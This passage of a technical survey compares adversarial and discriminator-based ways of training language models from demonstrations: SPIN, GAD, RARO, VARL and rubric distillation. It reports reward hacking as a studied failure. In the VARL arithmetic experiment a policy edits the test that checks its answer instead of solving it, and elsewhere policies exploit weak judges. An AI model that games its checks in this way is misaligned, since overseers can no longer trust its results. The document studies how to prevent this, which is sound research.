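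In 2024, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) dropped the separate discriminator. It applies DPO in rounds to demonstrations and the policy's own answers. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, explains that the previous version of the policy generates the rejected answers and serves as DPO's reference model. The log ratio between the new and old policies acts as the discriminator's score, so a single update trains both the policy and the discriminator. But the rejected answers become outdated during each round because they all come from the old policy.

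*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. On a set of public benchmarks, the first iteration performed as well as DPO with 62,000 new preference examples, and the second did better than DPO on most of the datasets.

Other teams had less success. Sun and van der Schaar found no improvement over SFT after three rounds on harmlessness. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ran three rounds of a similar procedure on mathematics problems with models of three sizes. Every round at every size left the policy less accurate than SFT alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 42.3% with SFT alone, and 36.9%, 36.5% and 32.8% after the first, second and third rounds. One likely reason is that the loss treats the policy's answer as the worse one even when it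 is correct.

### Generative adversarial distillation

In 2025, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* returned to using a separate discriminator. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a student model on text from a teacher whose internal probabilities are unavailable. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns its final internal state into a score. For each prompt, the student writes eight responses $y_1,\dots,y_8$, and the discriminator compares each one with the teacher's response $y_T$. Its loss is

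$$-\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_T)-r(x,y_i)\big),$$

and the student trains with GRPO on the scores $r(x,y_i)$. Before this stage comes a warm-up of one pass through the data. The student learns to predict the teacher's responses by SFT while the discriminator learns to separate the two models. Two adversarial passes follow. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

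GPT-4o scored the students on 500 held-out prompts from the same source. The teacher scored 51.7, with an average response of 329 tokens.

| Student | Before | SFT | GAD | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
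| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat SFT for all five students, and the largest student scored slightly above its teacher. The advantage was often larger on three other sets of prompts, where SFT sometimes lowered the score. For three students, human annotators compared GAD's responses with those of the original and SFT versions. GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons.

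Differences in response length complicate these results. SFT matched the teacher's length closely, but the GAD students' responses were 13% to 33% longer. According to the paper, GAD maintains the original student's length distribution. That is roughly true on the other prompt sets, but on the main one the 14-billion-parameter student's responses grew from 322 tokens to 439. An ideal retrained discriminator would have penalised the extra length. If GPT-4o and the annotators favoured longer answers, length explains some of the gain.

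The SFT students also repeated more of the teacher's short phrases than the GAD student did, at least at 14 billion parameters, yet they scored lower. The paper concludes that SFT memorises local wording while GAD captures the teacher's global style. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't separate global style from quality.

The paper's ablations show that the student and discriminator need to be well matched. The 7-billion-parameter student's main score fell from 50.8 to 49.7 without its own warm-up and to 49.0 without the discriminator's. SFT alone gave 49.2, so the student gained nothing from the adversarial stage when the discriminator was poorly prepared. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

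Replacing the pairwise loss with ordinary classification also lowered that student's score, to 47.9. The ideal discriminator scores are the same under both losses, up to a constant for each prompt, so the difference must come from how well the discriminator learns them. Pairwise comparison may be easier to learn because both responses answer the same prompt, so the discriminator doesn't need a scale that works across prompts.

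### A critic that reasons before it judges

RARO, a method that Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses a discriminator they call a critic. The critic reads a question with one answer from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them in words, and then picks an answer or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both the policy and the critic, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

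The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's and, in the mathematics experiments, 0.55 for a tie. It therefore does best by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that classified each answer on its own as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy improved, the critic's classifications became close to random because it had no other answer for comparison. When two answers are equally good, a random classification gives one a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, and the policy learns from that difference. If the critic declares a tie instead, both answers get 0.6, and the policy isn't trained to prefer either one.

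They tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models:

- **Countdown** asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers.
- **DeepMath** is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems with known answers.
- **Poetry writing** uses about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged the results.

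| Task and model | Before | SFT | RARO | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B, wins against the published poem | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The critic in RARO never had access to a program that checks answers, yet on Countdown the policy performed nearly as well as one trained with such a program. The gap was wider on DeepMath, where checking an answer often requires solving the problem.

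Two features of the mathematics tasks favour the method. First, the critic receives only the final answers, which may be as short as "y = x" and so contain few cues to authorship other than whether they are correct. Second, although the reward still depends on authorship, the prompt directs the critic from the start to pick the correct answer.

Cai and colleagues also tested directly whether RARO's critic can rank the policy's own answers. They sampled 16 answers to each question and ran a knockout tournament, with the critic choosing the winner of each pair. On DeepMath this raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic had learned a good deal about correctness. Some of that ability was already present in the original model, which gained 6.6 points from a tournament before any training. In poetry, the tournament left the 7B model's win rate at 25.0% and raised its average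 score only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Training with the critic had improved the policy's poems, but GPT-5 judged the critic's choices among them hardly better than random ones.

Cai and colleagues removed parts of RARO one at a time on DeepMath with the 1.5B model. Each figure has an uncertainty of about two points.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
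| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No older answers in the critic's training | 35.4% |

Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, and the policy stopped learning. Even with the full method, about 70% of verdicts were ties. The policy answered well under half of the test problems correctly, so if the training problems were about as hard, the critic must have declared ties on many wrong answers, each of which earned the policy a reward of 0.6.

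The critic needs to train on older answers because the policy can return to tricks that the critic can no longer detect. Cai and colleagues take half of the critic's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. When they removed the store, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output only ties. Training on poetry remained unstable even with the store. Both models' rewards rose and fell, and so did the validation score, although it trended upward overall. They don't know how much of this instability comes from poetry having several equally good styles and how much comes from a fault in training.

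### Keeping old negatives

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* finds the same weakness in GAD, whose discriminator trains only on the student's latest responses. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, even though the student could easily start inventing them again.

The paper's remedy is to fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons drawn from the 4,096 most recent, which cover about 16 training steps. The batch stays the same size, so the discriminator needs no extra training. The student still learns only from its new responses.

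The experiments used GPT-5-Chat's responses to train a Qwen student and a Llama student. Three judges scored both students on four sets of prompts, and the pool scored higher than GAD in all 24 comparisons. Averaged over the prompt sets, the gain was between 1.0 and 2.0 points for each combination of student and judge. The comparisons share prompts and responses, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests, as the paper acknowledges. But the researchers trained each student three times with different random seeds, which few studies of this method do.

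Training also became steadier. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy at telling the teacher's response from the student's fell below chance six times with GAD and once with the pool. Its lowest accuracy was 41.4% with GAD and 46.1% with the pool. When accuracy is below chance, the discriminator rewards the student for being less like the teacher, so even brief dips can do harm.

Old negatives also change the reward's target. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the student now does too, but half of the negatives come from earlier students that gave A half the time. The ideal score still favours A by 0.77, which pushes the student to give A more often than the teacher does. With a pool that covers only 16 steps, this bias soon shrinks, because the older responses come from a nearly identical student. It may last longer in a store like RARO's, which keeps everything.

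### Scores that barely differ

The discriminator's accuracy measures how well it separates the teacher from the student, but the student learns from differences in score among its own responses. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GAD's loss can reduce those differences. If the teacher's response scores 0 and two student responses score −1 and −3, the average loss is 0.181. If both student responses score −2, it falls to 0.127. When the teacher's score and the student's average score are fixed, the loss is lowest if all of the student's responses to a prompt have the same score.

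This is compatible with the proof that the ideal pairwise score is a density ratio, which usually differs between responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which the teacher sometimes writes each response that the student writes. With one teacher response per prompt, the discriminator is never trained on the student's responses labelled as the teacher's, so it can learn to score some of them higher than others only by generalising from other prompts.

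Flat scores are harmful because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so when the scores barely differ, small errors become full-sized rewards. In a GAD run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation less than 0.15 times the overall standard deviation. In another experiment, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

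Cui, Zhu and colleagues add a small term to the discriminator's loss that pulls the sorted scores for each prompt toward the spacing of a bell curve. Before GRPO uses the scores, they also standardise them and raise the absolute value of each one to the power 1.5, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking while widening the gaps between the best and worst responses. With both changes, fewer than 2% of groups had such flat scores, and every one of those groups consisted of eight identical responses.

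The changes raised the score of a Qwen2.5-3B student from 48.4 to 50.2, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge. Both were needed to reach that score after one adversarial pass, since the extra loss term alone lowered it to 47.5. The results for GAD were also less favourable than those in the paper that introduced it. On the main prompts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama student scored 42.6 after GAD and 43.0 after SFT alone.

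The new loss term pushes a group's scores apart even when they should be equal. When the policy matches the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator gives every response the same score. Forcing the scores apart then creates an arbitrary ranking, which GRPO magnifies. RARO's ties avoid this problem only by giving the policy no signal. In both cases, the discriminator provides little useful signal once the policy is close to the demonstrator.

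### When the policy can't match the demonstrator

Policies in these experiments were still easy to distinguish from the models they imitated. In one run in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, GAD's discriminator picked out the teacher's response 89% of the time on average over the adversarial stage. A small student may never match the ability of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so the loop will continue to push it toward whatever features of the teacher's responses it can match.

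In the four-answer example, the reverse KL divergence from the model to the humans is 1.86 nats, and style accounts for 1.76 of them. A policy that can't become more accurate can still remove 94% of the divergence by adopting the human style. Copying a harmless habit still uses up training and raises the reward without improving the answers.

Paul Christiano describes the underlying difficulty in *Against mimicry*, an early essay on his AI control blog. When a system can't imitate a person perfectly, the outcome depends on how it approximates imitation, and the best imitation it can manage may not be the most useful behaviour.

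Suppose an expert answers a hard question correctly 95% of the time, gives a confident wrong answer 4% of the time, and admits to being unsure 1% of the time. A weaker policy can answer correctly only 20% of the time. To minimise reverse KL, it must split the other 80% in the expert's 4:1 ratio, giving confident wrong answers 64% of the time and admitting to being unsure 16% of the time. The ideal discriminator then gives both responses the same logit, −2.77. Most users would much prefer the admission, but the expert rarely needed to make one.

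Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, though he also thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation. The adversarial loop also maximises a score, but the score comes from the discriminator instead of a rater. A human rater could disregard a difference in formatting and give credit for an honest admission. The discriminator learns only from authorship labels, so on this question it learns that an admission is as unlike the expert as a confident mistake.

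## Adding a separate measure of quality

A developer who can score quality separately can use the discriminator only to keep responses close to the demonstrations. The quality score can come from a program that checks answers, a language model judge or a written rubric.

### Correctness times the discriminator's score

Damani and colleagues call their version of this VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The reward is a product:

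$$R(x,y)=C(x,y)\;D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and $\phi$ is the feature map. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy. The table compares this reward with an ideal discriminator's output in the original four-answer example.

| Answer | Discriminator alone | VARL |
|---|---|---|
| Human style, correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Human style, wrong | 0.82 | 0 |
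| Model style, correct | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Model style, wrong | 0.05 | 0 |

The scores for correct answers differ slightly because VARL's discriminator trains only on policy samples that passed the verifier. The reward multiplies the discriminator's score for a failed response by zero, so that score doesn't need to be accurate. Leaving out failures also prevents the discriminator from telling the two sources of text apart by obvious mistakes, which the verifier already catches.

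The demonstrations should pass the same check as the policy's samples. If the demonstrations contain mistakes and the samples don't, the discriminator can learn to treat a mistake as a sign that an answer is a demonstration. The verifier cancels the reward for any answer in which it catches a mistake, but an answer with a mistake it misses would then score higher than a correct one.

In VARL, once the policy matches the demonstrators' style, a correct answer still receives a reward of 0.5 and a wrong one receives 0. A policy that is more accurate than the demonstrators can also keep that advantage, which it would lose if a retrained discriminator were the only reward.

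Multiplication works only if the discriminator's part of the reward is never negative. If that part were the logit, a correct answer in the model style would earn −2.20 and a wrong answer would earn 0, so the policy could raise its reward by answering incorrectly. With $\log D$, which is always negative, every correct answer would score below every wrong one. Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself, which stays between 0 and 1 and so also limits how much one response can affect an update.

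They argue that the product makes correctness the primary objective. This is true for a single response, but the policy can still raise its average reward while becoming less accurate. Suppose again that 40% of the model's human-style answers are correct and 62% of its other answers are, and that training changes only how often it uses each style. With an ideal retrained discriminator, the policy would end up using the human style 87% of the time, and its overall accuracy would fall from 60% to 43%. Real training can also improve accuracy within each style, and VARL's accuracy didn't fall like this in the experiments.

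### Three experiments

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks with different kinds of quality measure.

| | Program repair | Stories | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | Qwen2.5-3B after SFT |
| Demonstrations | Human repairs | Human stories from Reddit | Solutions by o4-mini |
| Quality measure in training | Unit tests | A judge compares the story with a human one | A checker that the policy can edit |
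| Result before VARL | 50% correct | 2% wins against human stories | 20% truly correct |
| Result after VARL | 65% correct | 22% wins | 60% truly correct |

On program repair, reinforcement learning with the unit tests alone reached about the same accuracy as VARL. But that policy tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to. VARL's repairs were close in size to the human ones, which matters to a programmer who has to review the change.

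For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 compared the finished policies' stories with human ones. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL but a much narrower range of stories. More than half of these stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in tone and style, but they still lost 78% of comparisons with human stories.

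The arithmetic task tests whether a discriminator can stop a policy from exploiting a flawed verifier. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. About 10% of o4-mini's demonstrations contain this kind of exploit. A policy trained only on the flawed verifier soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. VARL's policy started doing the same around step 30 but then almost stopped, and its true accuracy came close to that of a policy trained with a verifier it couldn't alter.

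Damani and colleagues suggest that once exploits became common, the discriminator classified them as the policy's output and lowered their reward. This explains why exploits became less frequent, but not why VARL's policy exploited the test only about 1% of the time, when a policy that matched the demonstrations would do so 10% of the time. The discriminator's training data may account for the difference. Half of each batch of negatives came from a random selection of all earlier passing samples, so exploits from around step 30 would have stayed in the data after the policy had mostly stopped producing them.

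They also tried the usual remedy, a KL penalty toward the SFT policy. With coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the policy exploited the test more than 96% of the time. They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, since a response with an edited test can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns that the SFT policy would produce.

The coefficients were also very small. Suppose the SFT policy edits the test in 1% of its responses. A policy that always edits it could have a KL divergence from the SFT policy of as little as 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100). At β = 0.01, the penalty would then be 0.046, compared with a reward of 1. A much larger coefficient might have discouraged the exploit, but it would also have made the arithmetic harder to learn. The experiment shows that VARL beat the KL penalties developers commonly use, but not that every KL penalty would fail.

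### Adding the two scores

A developer could also add the verifier's score to the discriminator's. Damani and colleagues found that this made little difference on program repair but gave much worse results on the arithmetic task.

Suppose the discriminator gives a score of 0.01 to a response with an edited test and 0.5 to an honest attempt, and that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, as they did at the start.

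| | Edited test | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Product of the scores | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With the sum, editing the test gives the policy more reward than honest attempts do until those attempts succeed more than 51% of the time, and the policy may never get enough practice to reach that rate. With the product, an exploit that the discriminator detects gets almost no reward. Program repair had no such easy exploit, and smaller edits raised the reward under either rule.

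The additive version gave both scores equal weight. In this example, multiplying the discriminator's score by anything above about 1.6 would make honest attempts the better choice from the start. So the additive reward may have failed because of its weights. Multiplying the two scores together has a practical advantage because the developer doesn't have to find the right weights.

### The discriminator without the verifier

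For each task, Damani and colleagues also trained a policy using only the discriminator's score as the reward. These runs are the most direct test of whether a reward learned only from demonstrations tracks quality, because the starting model, demonstrations and training procedure were otherwise almost the same as in VARL.

In all three tasks, the policy picked up the demonstrators' visible habits but gained little or nothing in measured quality. On program repair, it learned to make edits about as large as human ones but didn't fix more programs. On the arithmetic task, it rarely edited the test, but its true accuracy hardly improved. Its stories stayed close to the human ones in tone and structure, but its win rate rose only slightly.

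The discriminator had a better chance to learn correctness here than in VARL because no verifier filtered the policy's samples. About half of its negatives were failed repairs at first. If all the human repairs passed their tests, a discriminator that scored programs only on whether they worked would have had an AUC of 0.75. Correctness was therefore a strong cue to authorship, and the policy's lack of progress suggests that the discriminator couldn't detect it.

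Short training is another possible explanation. One pass through the 22,000 examples takes about 170 steps, and the policy didn't train during the first 20. Bou and colleagues argue that a retrained discriminator eventually moves on to deeper properties, but that may take longer than one pass. However, VARL's policy gained 15 percentage points in the same number of steps, so a policy could learn to repair programs in that time if the reward followed correctness.

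RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, also had no verifier, yet it made large gains in mathematics. Its success on Countdown is especially hard to reconcile with the result of the discriminator-only run on arithmetic, because both tasks require a small Qwen2.5 model to combine given numbers to reach a target. Nobody has tested why the results differ, so the following explanations are conjectures.

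RARO's critic reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, so it can work out whether an expression equals 24. VARL's discriminator is a language model with a classification layer that produces a score directly, so it has to do any arithmetic internally. This difference seems the most likely explanation for the results on the two arithmetic tasks. It also fits RARO's ablation, in which a critic that couldn't reason eventually declared only ties.

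RARO's critic receives the expert's answer alongside the policy's. If the two final answers are identical, the critic can't distinguish the expert's from the policy's, and its best choice is a tie, which still earns the policy a reward. On problems with one correct answer, the pairing therefore works somewhat like an answer key, even if the critic can't solve the problem. VARL's discriminator scores one response at a time, without the human repair for comparison. Pairing would probably help less with programs, since two correct repairs can look quite different.

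RARO's critic reads only a short final answer, whereas a critic that reads a whole program can also see how large the edit was. This difference may explain the program-repair result, but it explains less about the arithmetic puzzles, where the files contained little besides a short expression and a standard test.

RARO's training may also have run longer. Cai and colleagues report that it needed more iterations on Countdown than training with a verifier, because the critic must learn to tell the answers apart before its reward is useful. A developer could test these explanations separately by training on program repair for the same number of steps with two critics, one that reasons and one that also sees the human repair.

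### A discriminator alongside a learned reward

In VARL's program-repair experiment, unit tests provide a fairly dependable measure of quality. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) started with a much weaker measure in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Its main reward comes from models trained to recognise whether a melody and a chord sequence belong together. Reinforcement learning on that reward produced chords that fitted the melody but repeated a few safe choices, which one musician called boring.

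Wu and colleagues added a discriminator trained to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from composed ones. Its only input was the chords, and they used the coherence models to assess whether the chords suited the melody. The total reward was the sum of the coherence score, rule-based penalties and the discriminator's reward, $-\log(1-D)$. In the table, harmony is the share of the melody that falls on a note of the current chord, and diversity estimates the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

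| | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| With the discriminator's weight doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| Composed chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity held up across three random seeds, averaging 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. Authorship is a useful signal here because the policy's chords are easiest to recognise by their repetition, which also makes them dull. Doubling the discriminator's weight made harmony worse than using no discriminator, so an additive reward needs careful weighting.

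Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They rated it significantly higher than an earlier reinforcement learning system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. The earlier system had trained on less data and without a bonus for varied output, so these ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

The discriminator couldn't replace the rules either. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the policy began to produce invalid chord sequences, even though these should be easy to distinguish from composed music. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed most of the problem.

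### Rubrics in place of the discriminator

A developer can also drop the discriminator and use the demonstrations to write down what a good answer should contain. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, do this with a teacher model and a smaller student:

1. For each prompt, the teacher model reads four of its own responses and eight of the student's.
2. It writes 4 to 12 criteria that these responses suggest, such as "correctly factorises the expression", and gives each a weight.
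3. It then checks each student response against each criterion, without seeing the teacher's responses or being told who wrote the one it is checking.
4. The student's reward is the weighted share of criteria that its response meets.

The comparison between teacher and student affects which criteria the rubric contains, but the reward depends on whether the response meets them. A response doesn't earn points for sounding like the teacher unless the teacher has written a criterion about style.

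They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems. One of their baselines was GAD, the adversarial distillation method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.2% |
| Discriminator (GAD) | 27.5% |
| Rubric written from one teacher response and the student's responses | 47.1% |
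| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 60.8% |
| One overall score from the teacher | 62.5% |
| Full rubric method | 65.0% |

The rubric method did far better than the discriminator, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on the rubric. Asking the teacher for an overall score gave 62.5%, and the rubric added only 2.5 points, which is less than one AIME problem. GPT-5.2 is much better at mathematics than the student, whereas the discriminator in the original version of GAD starts as a copy of the student. The comparison may therefore mainly show that a capable judge of correctness is more useful than a classifier trained on authorship.

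Rubrics written from a single teacher response did much worse than rubrics written from the prompt alone, which is a reason for caution about demonstrations. Hong and colleagues explain that criteria based on one answer can inherit its approach and penalise other valid solutions. A rubric can therefore also pick up a source cue, though a developer can read the criteria and remove it.

They also tested how well two rewards separated correct from incorrect student responses. The rubric reward had an AUC of 0.90, while the teacher's log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.35, so the teacher tended to assign higher probability to the student's wrong answers than to its right ones. That likelihood corresponds to $\log p$ in the ideal discriminator's score, $\log p-\log\pi$. They didn't test the full ratio, but the result is more evidence that a response typical of a strong model isn't necessarily correct.

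### When the quality measure is weak or missing

A policy can exploit a separate quality measure just as it can a discriminator. In the story experiment, the policy trained on the judge's verdict alone came to write ominous, overwritten stories, and GPT-5.5 still rated them slightly above VARL's. Changing the judge didn't expose the problem, perhaps because each comparison included only one of the policy's stories. With rubrics, the same teacher model writes and applies the criteria, so Hong and colleagues warn that a student may learn the teacher's biases as if they were rules.

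A discriminator can catch an exploit only if the exploit is rare in the demonstrations and visible in the discriminator's input. In the arithmetic task, the input included both the solution file and the test file, so the discriminator could detect an edited test. If a developer had removed the test file to eliminate irrelevant cues, that might have hidden the exploit too. An exploit that appeared in most demonstrations would look like expert behaviour, and the discriminator would reward it.

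The developer also needs a measure to add, and many of the tasks that make demonstrations attractive have no verifier. Damani and colleagues list noisy verifiers and small sets of demonstrations as problems for future work. A language model can judge quality instead if people have checked that it agrees with experts on similar responses, but this check requires some of the quality judgements that the developer hoped to avoid. If the judge is reliable, the developer should also train a policy on its score alone, because the discriminator may add little. It added little in most of Wiliński and colleagues' comparisons between PARED and a plain average of two ratings.
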